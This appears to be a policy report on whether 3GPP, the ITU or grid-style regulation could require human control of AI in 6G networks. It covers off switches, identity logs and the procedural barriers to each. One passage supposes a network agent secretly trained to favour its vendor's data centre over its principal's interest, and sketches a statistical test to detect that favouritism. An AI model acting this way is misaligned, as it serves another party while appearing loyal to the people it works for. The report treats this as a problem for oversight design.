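3GPP often requires equipment to support a feature without requiring anyone to use it. For example, 5G base stations must be able to detect tampering with a user's data on the radio link, but the operator decides whether to turn this protection on. According to Ericsson's *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security*, a US advisory council recommends separately that vendors support encryption in 6G and that operators use it. The sample requirement about disabling AI applies mainly to vendors, so an operator could buy equipment with the switch and never test it.

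### What can still go into Release 21

In June 2026, 3GPP agreed on the timetable for its first 6G specifications. The table combines dates from Qualcomm (2026) and the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog.

| Date | What 3GPP plans to complete | What members can normally still add |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Service requirements, and the scope of the 6G radio work | Designs that meet the agreed requirements |
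| June 2028 | Architecture, with 80% due by March 2028 | Message formats and error codes for the agreed functions |
| December 2028 | Protocols, with the physical layer of the radio link due in September | Machine-readable definitions of the messages, and corrections |
| March 2029 | The machine-readable definitions | Essential corrections |

At the start of December 2026, members had a little over three months to add a service requirement, but they could work out the details later. If the requirements included a general sentence about operator control of AI, SA2 would have until June 2028 to decide that this meant a separate switch in each function. Without such a sentence, anyone proposing the switch would first have to persuade the other members that it belonged in the release.

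3GPP freezes a release so that companies can build equipment to it. After that, a plenary can add a function only if it agrees by consensus that the exception is justified. Corrections to a frozen release are routine. 3GPP was still changing Releases 17 and 18 in June 2026, according to WhatTheSpec's *Release planning*, although the plenary urged care because commercial networks already used them.

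A requirement that missed Release 21 could go into Release 22. Releases usually come about 18 months apart, so the first 6G networks, expected around 2030, might start without the requirement. Operators would then have to upgrade equipment already in service, some of which might have no conventional mode to return to.

### Who can take part, and who can block

3GPP's members are organisations, most of them companies. Its *Working Procedures* (2025) require each member to belong to one of the seven regional standards bodies and to commit to contributing to the work and using the results as far as it can. New work needs support from at least four members.

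3GPP groups try to decide everything by consensus, which Ngo and colleagues sum up as "no sustained objection". The formal definition doesn't require unanimity, but there is no consensus if an important part of the interests concerned keeps opposing a proposal on a substantial issue. If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. Companies in the same corporate group can cast up to 16 votes between them. If members cast 200 votes, four corporate groups with 16 each would have 64, or 32%, which is enough to block a proposal.

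The chair can also declare a "working agreement" when a small minority opposes a large majority. The group then proceeds with the majority's approach, but any member can force a vote. If the approach gets less than 71% of the vote, the group has to reverse every change it made based on it.

Delegates try hard to avoid votes. Kheirkhah's progress report describes a dispute in March 2026 over the widest radio channel that 6G should allow below 7 GHz. Operators wanted up to 400 MHz. Most phone and chip makers objected that this would use too much power and complicate the hardware, especially for transmissions from the phone. Delegates agreed on 400 MHz for transmissions to the phone and 200 MHz for transmissions from it, and left open whether to allow a wider uplink in a later release. A requirement to keep a non-AI mode in every function could end in a similar compromise, perhaps covering the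 core network in Release 21 and leaving base stations for later.

Another dispute concerned AI more directly. In November 2025, 3GPP's security group discussed user consent for collecting data on phones to train AI in the network. The chair asked for a show of hands on a statement that authorisation for the data processing needed to provide network services currently rests on arrangements between operators and subscribers, such as contracts. The meeting record (3GPP, 2025) lists 17 organisations in favour, mostly operators and network vendors. Four phone makers, Xiaomi, Apple, vivo and OPPO, objected. In a formal vote, the statement would pass with 81% (17 of 21), but sustained objections from the four could prevent consensus. The record lists the radio group's original question as postponed.

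The phone makers may have been defending their customers' privacy, their own control over the data, or both. No organisation on either list specifically represents subscribers.

### Are AI developers or safety bodies in the room?

Some AI developers take part in 3GPP. Google and NVIDIA, for example, both backed a design for the 6G core. ABI Research's list of supporters at the May 2026 meeting includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and no AI safety institute, consumer group or civil liberties organisation. The list covers only the supporters of two designs, so these organisations may still take part in 3GPP. But it suggests that they had little part in one of the most important decisions about AI in the core.

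Public bodies do take part in 3GPP. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was among the 17 supporters in the show of hands. The US First Responder Network Authority, which Congress created in 2012, sends engineers to 3GPP, and its duties include representing police, fire and ambulance services in standards bodies. One of its engineers reports on the June plenaries in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* (Lipford, 2026).

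An AI safety institute could do the same if a regional body accepted it as a member. It would get a vote in a working group at the second ordinary meeting it attended in person, and lose that vote after missing three in a row. Its main expense would be employing engineers who know the specifications well enough to draft changes and persuade at least three other members to support them.

Writing to 3GPP from outside is cheaper but seems much less effective. The services plenary received 18 formal letters in June 2026 and replied to one, according to WhatTheSpec's *What the meeting actually did*. The letter it answered came from an ETSI committee and concerned accessibility in emergency communications. Ten public bodies also asked 3GPP, in a submitted paper, to design 6G to be secure from the start. The plenary noted the paper, and the public bodies withdrew a revised version.

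In March 2026, the seven governments in the Global Coalition on Telecoms (2026), including the US, UK and Japan, published principles on what they want from industry for 6G security and resilience. Infosecurity Magazine's *Coalition of Western Countries Launches 6G Cybersecurity Guidelines* reports that there are four principles for security and four for resilience, and that the coalition expects 6G to have AI built in. The principles may influence companies that sell to those governments, but 3GPP doesn't have to adopt them.

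### How law put public requirements into the specifications

Governments have had more success when they passed a law first. Under 3GPP's procedures, specifications must include options needed to meet a regulatory requirement in any country or region, and the technical groups should not debate whether to include them. Members still decide how those options work.

**Lawful interception.** In 1994 the US Congress required telecom carriers to be able to intercept communications for police with legal authority. The law listed the capabilities and left the design to industry. A carrier that followed an industry standard counted as compliant, but the Federal Communications Commission could add requirements if the standard fell short. In 1999 it added six capabilities that the FBI had asked for, and the following year a court sent four of them back for better justification. Many other countries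 also have interception laws, and 3GPP now has interception specifications for all three stages. The group that writes them includes both government agencies and companies. 3GPP's *Study on Lawful Interception for 6G* (2026) was in draft in January 2026, long before the 6G architecture was settled.

3GPP's specifications can accommodate different national rules, as they do for emergency calls. US operators must connect a 911 call even from a phone without a subscription. In 2009, Germany stopped accepting emergency calls from phones without a SIM card because of hoaxes.

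**Public warning.** Japan needed earthquake alerts to reach phones before the shaking, and 3GPP specified that the first short alert should arrive within four seconds. The US passed a law on mobile alerts in 2006. In 2018 the EU required its members to have public warning systems by June 2022. A single 3GPP warning system can now carry several national versions. 6G will have to continue these services. Kheirkhah's report lists emergency calls and public warning among the "essential and regulatory services" in 3GPP's study of core protocols.

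In all three cases, engineers could observe the result the government wanted, whether that was an agency receiving a copy of a call, an ambulance service answering, or an alert appearing within four seconds. A law requiring 6G operators to be able to run their networks without AI would fit this pattern well, but one requiring network AI to be "aligned" or "fair" would fit only after someone had defined how to measure those qualities.

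A law in one large market might be enough to get the option into the specifications, and vendors often build one product for many countries. But the option would be compulsory only where that law applied. There is no obvious law to cite yet. The EU AI Act's requirement for a stop button covers high-risk systems, a category that probably excludes most AI in mobile networks.

Equipment built to meet a public requirement can also be misused. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used interception features in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A compulsory log of AI agents' actions would need strong protection from the start.

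### A speech codec approved before its training data

The AI speech codec for satellite calls went to the services plenary in June 2026. Subscribers would hear its effects, and operators wanted it quickly. According to Kheirkhah's report, the plenary had asked its media group in March to prioritize satellite voice and return in June with a plan.

The companies revised their proposal during the June meeting, and the plenary approved it without settling the question of training data. WhatTheSpec's *The new work*, drawing on the draft record, says the plenary asked its chair to inform the Project Co-ordination Group, which oversees 3GPP's work. Each of the seven regional bodies has one vote there, so if all of them take part in a vote, a decision needs at least five.

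Recordings of people's voices may be personal data, and some will be under copyright. Legal responsibility for them is harder to assign at 3GPP than at a company, because 3GPP isn't a legal entity. It isn't obvious who would sign a licence or answer a complaint from someone whose voice was recorded.

The choice of recordings also affects who gets good service. A codec trained mainly on English and Mandarin might garble a language with different sounds. 3GPP tested earlier codecs on listeners in several languages. It could set a minimum quality for each language group and reject a model that fell below it, without examining the model's weights. This would be a requirement on how well an AI serves different people, and it would fit 3GPP's usual way of working.

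The plenary reasonably passed a legal question to a higher body, which may well answer it before the codec is finished. Still, the approval shows that strong commercial demand can get AI work started while an important question about it remains open. If the answer comes late, companies may have to replace data they have already used to train and test their models.

### Testing three requirements

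Given how 3GPP works, a proposed requirement has to be testable on any vendor's equipment, make no demands on the inside of the model, and be acceptable to all the main groups of members. (The first condition rests on Ngo and colleagues' reading of a single release.)

| Sample requirement | Testable across vendors | Makes no demands on the model | Acceptable to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can disable AI in each function and basic service continues | Yes | Yes | Probably |
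| Every agent action carries the requester's identity and is logged | Yes, if the action crosses an interface | Yes | Uncertain |
| The agent pursues no goal but its principal's | No | No | Unlikely |

To test the off switch, a laboratory could connect simulated phones to a core function, disable the AI and check that the phones can still register, open a data connection and call the emergency services. The laboratory would only need to know whether the function contained a model. Vendors would have to declare this, since otherwise a vendor could describe a trained controller as ordinary software and leave out the switch. Phones already report their AI features under Release 19, so there is a precedent for such a declaration.

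3GPP would also need to define "basic service" as a list of procedures with time limits. Even then, the test would show only that the conventional mode works. A function could pass with 1,000 simulated phones and fail in a city at rush hour, because 3GPP doesn't decide how much capacity an operator buys. Members seem likely to accept the requirement, since they reached consensus on operator control in May.

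To test the identity requirement, a tester could send 1,000 requests from ten known sources and have the first agent pass some of them to a second agent. Each command that reached a network function should include the identity of the original source and match one log entry. If 30 commands included only the second agent's identity, the product would fail.

Some actions don't have a single requester. An agent might reroute traffic to satisfy 40 people's requests at once, or to save energy under the operator's policy. The record would then have to list all 40 people or refer to the policy. When a decision stays inside one function, such as a scheduler's choice of which phone goes next, there is no command for a tester to read, so an interface test can't check everything the word "every" covers. Members might also object to the cost or to another company reading their logs, and they have already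 dropped one such link from their drafts.

The requirement about goals fails for a deeper reason, which is that a test at the interface can't show why an agent sent a command. Suppose two agents each send a passenger's video call through the data centre that is fastest that day. One chose it for its speed, and the other chose it because the agent's vendor owns it and trained the agent to favour it. Their commands are identical. More tests would help, but an agent can pass any fixed set of them and behave differently in a situation that the set left out. Members would also have to agree on who the principal is, which their draft requirements leave undefined.

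3GPP could instead test for particular kinds of disloyalty. For example, it could require that an agent not favour its vendor's services over equally good alternatives. To check this, a laboratory could offer the agent two routes, identical except that its vendor owns one of them, 1,000 times in random order. An agent with no preference would choose its vendor's route about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, so choosing it 620 times would be very unlikely by chance. This requirement would set no rules for the model itself, though vendors that own data centres might object. The tests would also catch only the forms of favouritism that someone had thought to test for.

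### The part that depends on the IETF

To meet the identity requirement, each message needs a field for the requester's name, but 3GPP may not design the format of many messages between agents. Liang and Yu's slides show agents within the operator's network, and agents in outside companies, communicating through protocols from the IETF, the internet standards body. The protocol between a phone and the network could come from either 3GPP or the IETF.

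In early 2027, at about the time the service requirements freeze, 3GPP is due to decide whether to refer to these protocols. In the third quarter, it is due to decide how to use or extend them, which will leave roughly nine months before the architecture freezes. The schedule is tight because the slides show the IETF only considering new AI working groups in mid-2026.

If the IETF's protocol identifies only the agent that sent the latest message, 3GPP could ask the IETF to add another field or add one itself. Voice calls are a good precedent, since 4G and 5G calls use an IETF protocol with an extension that carries the caller's verified identity between networks that trust each other. If the protocol isn't ready in time, 3GPP could design its own or leave the choice to vendors. Leaving it to vendors would be bad for auditing, since each might record identity differently or not at all.

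Ngo and colleagues also report worries that agent protocols are "chatty" and unpredictable. If one request produces 200 messages between agents, a complete log grows quickly, so 3GPP might have to limit the log to messages that change something in the network.

The IETF is easier for outsiders to join because anyone can take part as an individual, without belonging to a member company. It works by "rough consensus". WhatTheSpec's *The IETF, and reading the record* explains that the chair considers whether the group has heard and answered an objection, not how many people are on each side. A safety researcher who couldn't realistically join 3GPP could still propose an identity field at the IETF, and it might end up in every 6G core that used the protocol.

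### Is 3GPP the right body?

The main argument for 3GPP is its reach. Kheirkhah's report cites a forecast of 3.5 billion 6G connections by 2035. One requirement in the specifications could affect nearly all of them, while a regulator or an operator acting alone would have to negotiate with each vendor. The timing is good too, because adding an off switch to a design costs a vendor less than adding one to equipment already on a mast. 3GPP's delegates also know which functions depend on one another, so they are less likely than legislators to demand something that would disconnect everyone.

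3GPP is less certain to act quickly. In June 2026 the chair of the radio plenary said that "no decisions were possible" on how operators would migrate from 5G to 6G, although operators had wanted an answer for over a year. Fewer companies would push for a proposal on AI oversight.

Critics could also object that 3GPP's members are mostly companies with products to sell. According to WhatTheSpec's *Inside one plenary*, the chair and vice-chairs of the services plenary come from Intel, China Mobile, LG Electronics and Deutsche Telekom. They have a duty to be impartial, but that duty doesn't give a say to the people whose service the AI rations. It would help if more public bodies joined, though companies would still greatly outnumber them.

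A harder objection is that 3GPP has no mandate to choose between people's interests. Its purpose is to write technical specifications, taking market requirements into account. If 3GPP decided how far a network may reduce service to save energy, a group of companies would be making that choice for people in nearly every country. This is a good reason to keep such choices out of the specifications, but a much weaker reason to leave out an off switch or a log, which a government or an operator could use whatever its priorities were.

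An off switch and a log that only the operator can read both give the operator more control. A roaming passenger whose picture has frozen would gain very little from either. To help her, 3GPP would need to specify how an authorised outsider could read the relevant log entries, much as it already specifies how an interception agency receives a call. A law would have to define who is authorised.

Operators may also leave optional features off or set them up badly. When Merlin Chlosta and colleagues tested twelve 4G networks in five European countries in 2019, they found misconfigured security in several, although the specifications provided the protection. Somebody had to check the live networks and have the authority to demand changes, because a more detailed specification wouldn't have fixed the misconfigurations.

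3GPP seems best suited to specifying the switch, the identity field and the log format, while legislators and regulators decide who must use them. 3GPP and lawmakers don't have to act at the same time. If Release 21 includes these tools, a country that passes a law in 2029 can order its operators to turn them on. Otherwise, the country may have to wait for a later release and for operators to replace or upgrade equipment they have only just bought.

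## Could the ITU set such requirements?

The ITU's members are 194 governments. Unlike the companies in 3GPP, they have the authority to choose between people's competing interests in their own countries. Companies and universities can join the ITU's technical work, but governments control its treaties and budget. The ITU could publish a standard saying that operators must be able to switch off the AI in their networks. However, a single government may be able to block its approval, and operators would have to follow it only where a government or customer made it compulsory.

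### What an ITU text can oblige anyone to do

| ITU text | Who agrees on it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Regulations | Governments, at a conference every three or four years | A treaty that binds member countries |
| Recommendation | A study group of governments and companies | Voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires it |
| Conference resolution | Governments | Directs the ITU's own work and invites governments to act |
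| Focus-group report | Whoever takes part, including non-members | None until a study group adopts some of it |

The Radio Regulations share out spectrum and limit interference between countries. Article 22 already requires an off switch, though not for AI. Every satellite must have a device that lets controllers stop its transmissions immediately by remote command. A faulty satellite can jam receivers in dozens of countries, and nobody can reach it to switch it off by hand.

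A similar treaty rule for AI in base stations would be harder to justify. A base station rarely interferes with anyone beyond the nearest border, and its operator can cut the power. The Regulations already cover an AI that causes interference abroad, because they apply to a transmitter whether a person or a model sets its transmit power. Governments set the main agenda for the 2027 conference in 2023, so a new subject would probably have to wait until about 2031, after the first 6G networks launch.

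A second treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, covers services between countries, which is closer to the roaming passenger's problem. Its 2012 version requires governments to encourage operators to give customers clear information about roaming prices. A similar clause could cover how a network's AI treats visitors, but it seems a long way off. Only 89 of the 144 countries entitled to sign the 2012 version did so at the conference, mainly because many others objected to provisions that touched on the internet. In 2026, some governments wanted to renegotiate the treaty and others wanted to stop reviewing it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

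### How a Recommendation gets approved

That leaves Recommendations, which the ITU can approve in two ways. For a purely technical text, a study group agrees that the draft is ready and the ITU posts it for four weeks. If no member makes a substantive comment, the ITU approves it. The ITU might use this process for a format for logging AI agents' actions.

Texts with regulatory or policy implications follow a slower procedure. Suppose India proposed a Recommendation that operators be able to disable AI in each core function while keeping basic service running.

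1. A study group drafts the text, which can easily take a year or two, and decides that it is ready.
2. The ITU consults governments for at least three months. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider approving it. If 60 governments reply, India needs 42.
3. The study group meets and approves the text if no government present objects.

A single government can block the text even if every other government at the meeting wants it. Delegates work hard to get governments with doubts to record them and let the text through, but no government has to agree. In 3GPP, by contrast, a proposal without consensus can pass with 71% of the vote.

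Members can also argue about which procedure applies. A log format is technical, but a requirement that operators keep the log for a year is policy. India might do better to split its proposal and send the technical part through the quick procedure. The tools would then exist sooner, and each government would decide who had to use them.

A government can make a Recommendation binding by citing it in a law or in operators' licences. For example, a regulator could require every operator to meet the Recommendation on disabling AI by 2030, and fine those that didn't. A state-owned operator or a government department could also require suppliers to meet it when buying equipment. Governments have another reason to use the ITU's text when they regulate products, because World Trade Organization rules generally require them to base such regulations on relevant international standards, unless those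 would be ineffective or inappropriate.

Some ITU Recommendations have been widely adopted without any law requiring them. X.509 sets the format of the digital certificates that secure websites, and H.264 compresses a large share of the world's video. Companies had good reason to adopt both, because otherwise their products would have worked with fewer other products. They don't have the same reason to add an off switch, because a base station without one can still communicate with phones.

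A Recommendation can have little effect when it has neither commercial appeal nor a law behind it. In 2012, the ITU approved Recommendation D.98, which encourages clearer information about mobile roaming and lower charges. The European Union had been capping roaming charges by law since 2007, and in 2017 it abolished most surcharges for travel between its members. Travellers within the EU pay less because of EU law, and would probably pay the same if D.98 didn't exist.

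### Could a safety test decide what counts as 6G?

The ITU's radio sector has more influence over 6G because it decides which technologies qualify as "IMT-2030", its name for 6G. Its Recommendation M.2160, from November 2023, lists 15 capabilities that 6G should have. One covers AI, but it is mainly about running and training AI for users of the network. Another is "security and resilience", which includes continuing to work correctly during and after a natural or man-made disturbance. A faulty model that a vendor sent to thousands of base stations could reasonably count as a man-made disturbance.

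M.2160 doesn't set minimum requirements. The radio sector planned to settle those, along with evaluation methods, by the end of 2026, accept candidate technologies from 2027 to early 2029, and publish the resulting standard in 2030. Independent groups help check the candidates.

For 5G, evaluators used simulation, calculation and inspection (reading the specification to see whether a feature is there). One simulated requirement protected phones with poor service. In a rural area, 95% of phones had to receive at least 0.12 bits per second for each hertz of spectrum, or 2.4 Mbit/s on a 20 MHz channel. A scheduler that maximised total data by giving distant phones no airtime would have failed. India also got a rural test with masts 6 km apart added to the evaluation. A government can therefore add a public concern to the requirements if it can express that concern as a number.

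This is fairly close to the protection that phones at the edge of a cell need from a badly trained scheduler. But the ITU evaluates a technology in simulation before launch, with a scheduler that the evaluators choose. It doesn't test the scheduler a vendor installs in 2032 or the retrained version that replaces it a month later.

Inspection would be a better way to evaluate an off switch. Evaluators used it to assess part of 5G's energy efficiency, checking that the technology let equipment sleep when there was no data to send. For 6G, they could check that every AI feature on the radio link has a conventional mode and that the network can order a phone back to it. Lin's proposed fallback for neural receivers would pass. Evaluators would have no agreed way to test a criterion that the AI be "trustworthy", and a 3GPP requirement about an agent's goals would have the same problem.

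A new criterion would also come late, because the requirements were due for completion by the end of 2026 and the radio sector would have to reopen them. The evaluation covers only the radio link, not the agents proposed for the core. The penalty for failing isn't very credible, since all the major vendors will be building 3GPP's technology by 2029 and the ITU would almost certainly allow more time for corrections before refusing to call it 6G.

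### What the two focus groups have done

An ITU study group can set up a focus group to explore a subject with outsiders. ITU's *Establishment of new Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence Native for Telecommunication Networks* (2024) announced one on 22 July 2024. The group's chair came from the Turkish operator Turkcell, and its one-year term could be extended. It covers the parts of a network other than the radio link and passes its results to Study Group 13, which works on future networks and decides whether to turn them into Recommendations.

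The group's founding document describes "AI-native" as "the pervasive use of AI" in every part of a system, along with the data infrastructure this needs. Its 2025 study of definitions proposed the looser phrase "a core component". The difference could matter if a law ever applied to "AI-native" networks. A 6G core that kept its AI in a separate domain and left its conventional functions unchanged wouldn't meet the first definition but might well meet the second. These definitions and the vocabulary the group also published in 2025 are useful to lawmakers, but they don't oblige an operator to do anything.

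The founding document lists trust as a topic. It says that AI-native components bring some uncertainty, and that the group should study the causes and propose practical solutions. But its aims on trust don't mention whose instructions the AI should follow or who could stop it.

Other parts of the plan could make the AI harder to stop. Under the plan, AI would replace "static, rule-based mechanisms" as required, possibly including entire communication layers. The group would also study AI models created inside the network and network architectures generated by AI. An operator that had replaced a whole layer with a trained model might have no rule-based version to fall back on.

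The ITU's newer group deals more directly with control. Developing Telecoms' *New ITU focus group aims to make agentic AI trustworthy and accountable* reports its launch in July 2026 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The group covers trust and identity for people and AI agents, and plans frameworks that keep "meaningful human control" over tasks such as operating critical infrastructure. Its planned outputs include ways to identify and find agents, methods for assuring their trustworthiness throughout their lifecycle, and benchmarks for assessing them continuously.

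Amir Banifatemi, one of the co-chairs, distinguishes identity (who is acting) from trustworthiness (how that actor can be expected to behave). Network AI needs both, because an agent with a verified identity, such as Harry's robot, may still serve its maker's interests. Continuous assessment could help with that problem and give operators a way to check agents after launch, which NGMN complains they lack.

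The focus group planned to hold its first meeting in Paris in November 2026, so it has not yet produced its frameworks. It reports to Study Group 17, which handles security and would have to take any Recommendation through the approval procedure. 3GPP plans to freeze its 6G service requirements in March 2027, probably before the focus group has finished much. The focus group's work seems more likely to influence operators' contracts and later 3GPP releases.

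Some study groups are already writing AI standards. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. Many, such as those on image compression, have nothing to do with controlling a network. The most relevant are a new standard on methods and metrics for monitoring AI, work on how agents communicate and collaborate, and emerging standards on security threats, trust frameworks and identity for agents. The report's summary of the study groups' work doesn't mention a way to switch an agent off.

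### The AI mandate before Doha

The ITU's highest decision-making body is its Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. The conference's Bucharest meeting adopted *Resolution 214* (2022) on the ITU's role in AI. The resolution's main instructions are for the ITU to continue its work on AI that makes telecommunications more efficient, encourage networks that support the use of AI, and share information and advice about AI's opportunities and challenges, particularly with developing countries.

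The words "safety", "risk", "control" and "accountability" don't appear in the resolution. The study groups have worked on trust and identity for agents anyway, so the omission may not make much difference. Some governments have still wanted an explicit mandate. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional body, prepared a common proposal for a resolution on standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. APT's *New Res (AI)* lists a lead contact at China Telecom and assisting contacts from India, Malaysia and Iran. The Indian contact is Avinash Agarwal, lead author of the ten-country comparison of telecom and AI laws.

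The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 and received six proposals to change Resolution 214. The consultant Anthony Rutkowski describes five of them as modest in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. They came from African, European and Arab countries, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics.

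The new term followed a State Department order to diplomats in September, which ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) traces to President Trump's attempt to rename the technology. The proposed ban also matched Trump's speech to the United Nations that month, in which he rejected international supervision of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Four years earlier, the United States and Canada had been among those that proposed Resolution 214.

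A ban on governance work would be difficult to apply, because engineers regard a command that disables an AI agent as ordinary network management, while regulators regard it as a way to govern AI. If the ban passed, a government could use it to challenge almost anything the new focus group wrote about human control, even in a text mostly about message formats.

### What governments agreed in Doha

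The conference ended with an agreement that included AI. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that the 179 countries taking part reached consensus on priorities, which will determine the ITU's work programmes. CircleID adds that 158 of them signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal results. (A country can miss the signing for administrative reasons, so the other 21 weren't necessarily objecting.)

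The agreed priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability. Both are engineering subjects that the ITU could pursue with or without a ban on governance work, so their inclusion doesn't show what happened to the American proposal. The wording of the AI resolution would show this, but only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, which the ITU posted on 27 November. A subscriber, journalist or AI safety researcher without an account therefore can't check what mandate governments gave the ITU on AI.

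### Are governments better placed than companies?

The ITU has an advantage in countries whose regulators have few engineers. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. A regulator with a staff of 30 is unlikely to write its own test for disabling AI in a core network, but it could easily copy an ITU Recommendation into its licences.

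The ITU could also help with roaming, where neither country's regulator is well placed to protect the passenger. Both governments belong to the ITU and could support a Recommendation that operators measure service for visitors separately from service for their own customers. Each government could then make the Recommendation compulsory at home. The passenger would benefit only if the country she was visiting did this, but both governments would have a reason to agree, because their own travellers would gain some protection in the other country.

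But governments don't always want what subscribers want. In 2019, Huawei, Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a replacement for the protocol that carries data across the internet. They argued that existing protocols couldn't meet future needs such as very short and predictable delays. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that the design included a command that would let a central part of the network cut off traffic to or from a particular address. Huawei presented New IP as a purely technical project, but critics saw it as a tool for censorship. The IETF told the ITU that it found no need for a new protocol, since engineers could extend the existing ones.

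By the end of 2020, the ITU's study groups had declined to start the work, although related ideas came back under other names. The ITU's consensus rules stopped a proposal that many governments and engineers considered dangerous, but they would also let a few governments block a useful proposal on AI.

New IP is also a warning that these safeguards could be misused. Auditors want every agent's request to carry a verified identity, and operators want to be able to stop an agent at once. A government could use the same two features to silence a critic. Any ITU text on switching off AI would need to say that the command only returns a function to conventional operation and can't disconnect a person. It would also need rules on who may read the identity records, and some governments would resist those rules.

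Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder still. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes Arnaud Taddei, the chair of Study Group 17, who complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is and said of China's participants, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". Companies that stay away give up influence over the drafts and may distrust the result because their competitors wrote it. A technically sound Chinese proposal on AI safety could still fail because the United States opposed any work on AI governance.

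People outside government and industry have little say in any of this. The UN human rights office found in its 2023 report *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* that technical standards can affect rights such as privacy and free expression, but that fees, travel costs, restricted documents and the expertise required keep many civil society groups out of the bodies that write them. It recommended, among other things, opening up participation and considering human rights throughout the process. The report covered standards bodies in general, and several of its criticisms also apply to 3GPP.

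The Doha conference had some of the same barriers. Apart from Palestine, which has a special status, only governments could propose changes to Resolution 214. Observers could submit documents for information, according to ITU's *Documents*. A civil liberties group that wanted the resolution to include a sentence about human control had to persuade a government to propose it. Some governments include outside experts in their delegations, but others would never consider it.

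Focus groups are much easier to join. The group on trust and identity is open to all experts, including specialists in law and policy, and hasn't yet settled its definitions. An AI safety researcher could propose, without a government's permission, that its frameworks include a tested way to stop an agent. Study Group 17 might later remove the idea, but its members would at least have to consider a written proposal.

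The ITU could leave the design of the switch to 3GPP. The ITU's 5G standard already refers to specifications that 3GPP wrote and regional bodies published. A Recommendation on AI could likewise cite 3GPP's command for disabling AI, list the basic services that must continue, and say how often an operator should test them. A regulator could then copy these requirements into a licence. If 3GPP leaves the switch out of Release 21, however, the Recommendation will have no command to cite.

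## Does the power grid assign responsibility more clearly?

An ITU Recommendation on switching off AI would be voluntary until a government or customer made it compulsory. In the United States, the reliability standards for the high-voltage power grid are law. Each standard lists the kinds of company that must follow it, a register lists those companies by name, and a federal regulator can fine them. Responsibility for large power stations and transmission lines is much clearer than in a mobile network. It is less clear for home batteries and rooftop solar panels, which often take commands over the internet from companies that aren't on the register.

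### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so supply has to match demand from one second to the next. Engineers track the balance through the frequency of the current, which should be 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because spinning generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. The generators' momentum slows these changes, which usually gives reserve power a few seconds to respond.

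The grid operator forecasts demand, keeps reserves ready and gives orders in an emergency. Generating companies run the power stations, solar farms and large batteries, and distributors run the local wires to homes and businesses. Equipment makers supply turbines, switches and inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current. Regulators approve the rules and often the prices.

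### Where AI advises and where it acts

Most of the documented AI in control rooms gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes machine learning as a way to give control-room staff real-time recommendations. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says AI has enormous potential but that PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, won't realise it overnight.

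*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the body that audits grid reliability in Texas, gives examples from several utilities. BGE in Maryland inspects lines with drones and image recognition. National Grid uses satellite data to predict where plants will grow near its equipment. Pacific Gas and Electric in California has demonstrated software that estimates how much current a line can safely carry in the day's weather. In Dziho's outline of real-time use, a person reviews the model's result before making a decision.

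That review matters because the models miss things. Dziho trained one to predict which points on a small test grid were likely to have voltage problems. It was right about 38 of 45 points, or 84%, but it missed 5 of the 21 with problems. Staff who took the absence of a warning as an all-clear would have overlooked nearly a quarter of them. (This was a demonstration for teaching, not a tool in use.)

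AI can also suggest when to take a line out of service for repairs, or which switches to open when a line is overloaded. Switching is difficult because each change alters the flow on many other lines. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents practise switching on simulated grids.

Software is more likely to act without approval when it controls batteries. At the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery in South Australia, Tesla's Autobidder software offers power to the market and then charges or discharges the battery, without a person approving each trade. The market operator still decides which offers to accept. Companies called aggregators do something similar with thousands of home batteries, selling their combined output as if it came from one power station.

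### The register of responsible companies

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an independent non-profit body, keeps a register of companies by function. A balancing authority matches supply and demand in its area, a transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines, and a reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can give orders to the others. One company can hold several of these roles, and PJM holds all three. According to Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, registration ensures that every area has companies to perform the required tasks, without duplication. By contrast, up to eleven organisations could influence the passenger's video call, and no register lists which one is responsible for the picture.

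The register also determines which company an AI in a control room works for. From January 2028, AESO's *TOP-001-AB-6*, Alberta's version of a NERC standard, will require each transmission operator to act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. An operator that follows bad advice from an AI still has that duty, regardless of its contract with the software vendor.

Individual staff have duties too. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires the people who control the grid in real time to be certified. A footnote in the previous version (2011) required staff without a certificate to work under the direct supervision of a certified person at the same desk, who had "ultimate responsibility" for the task.

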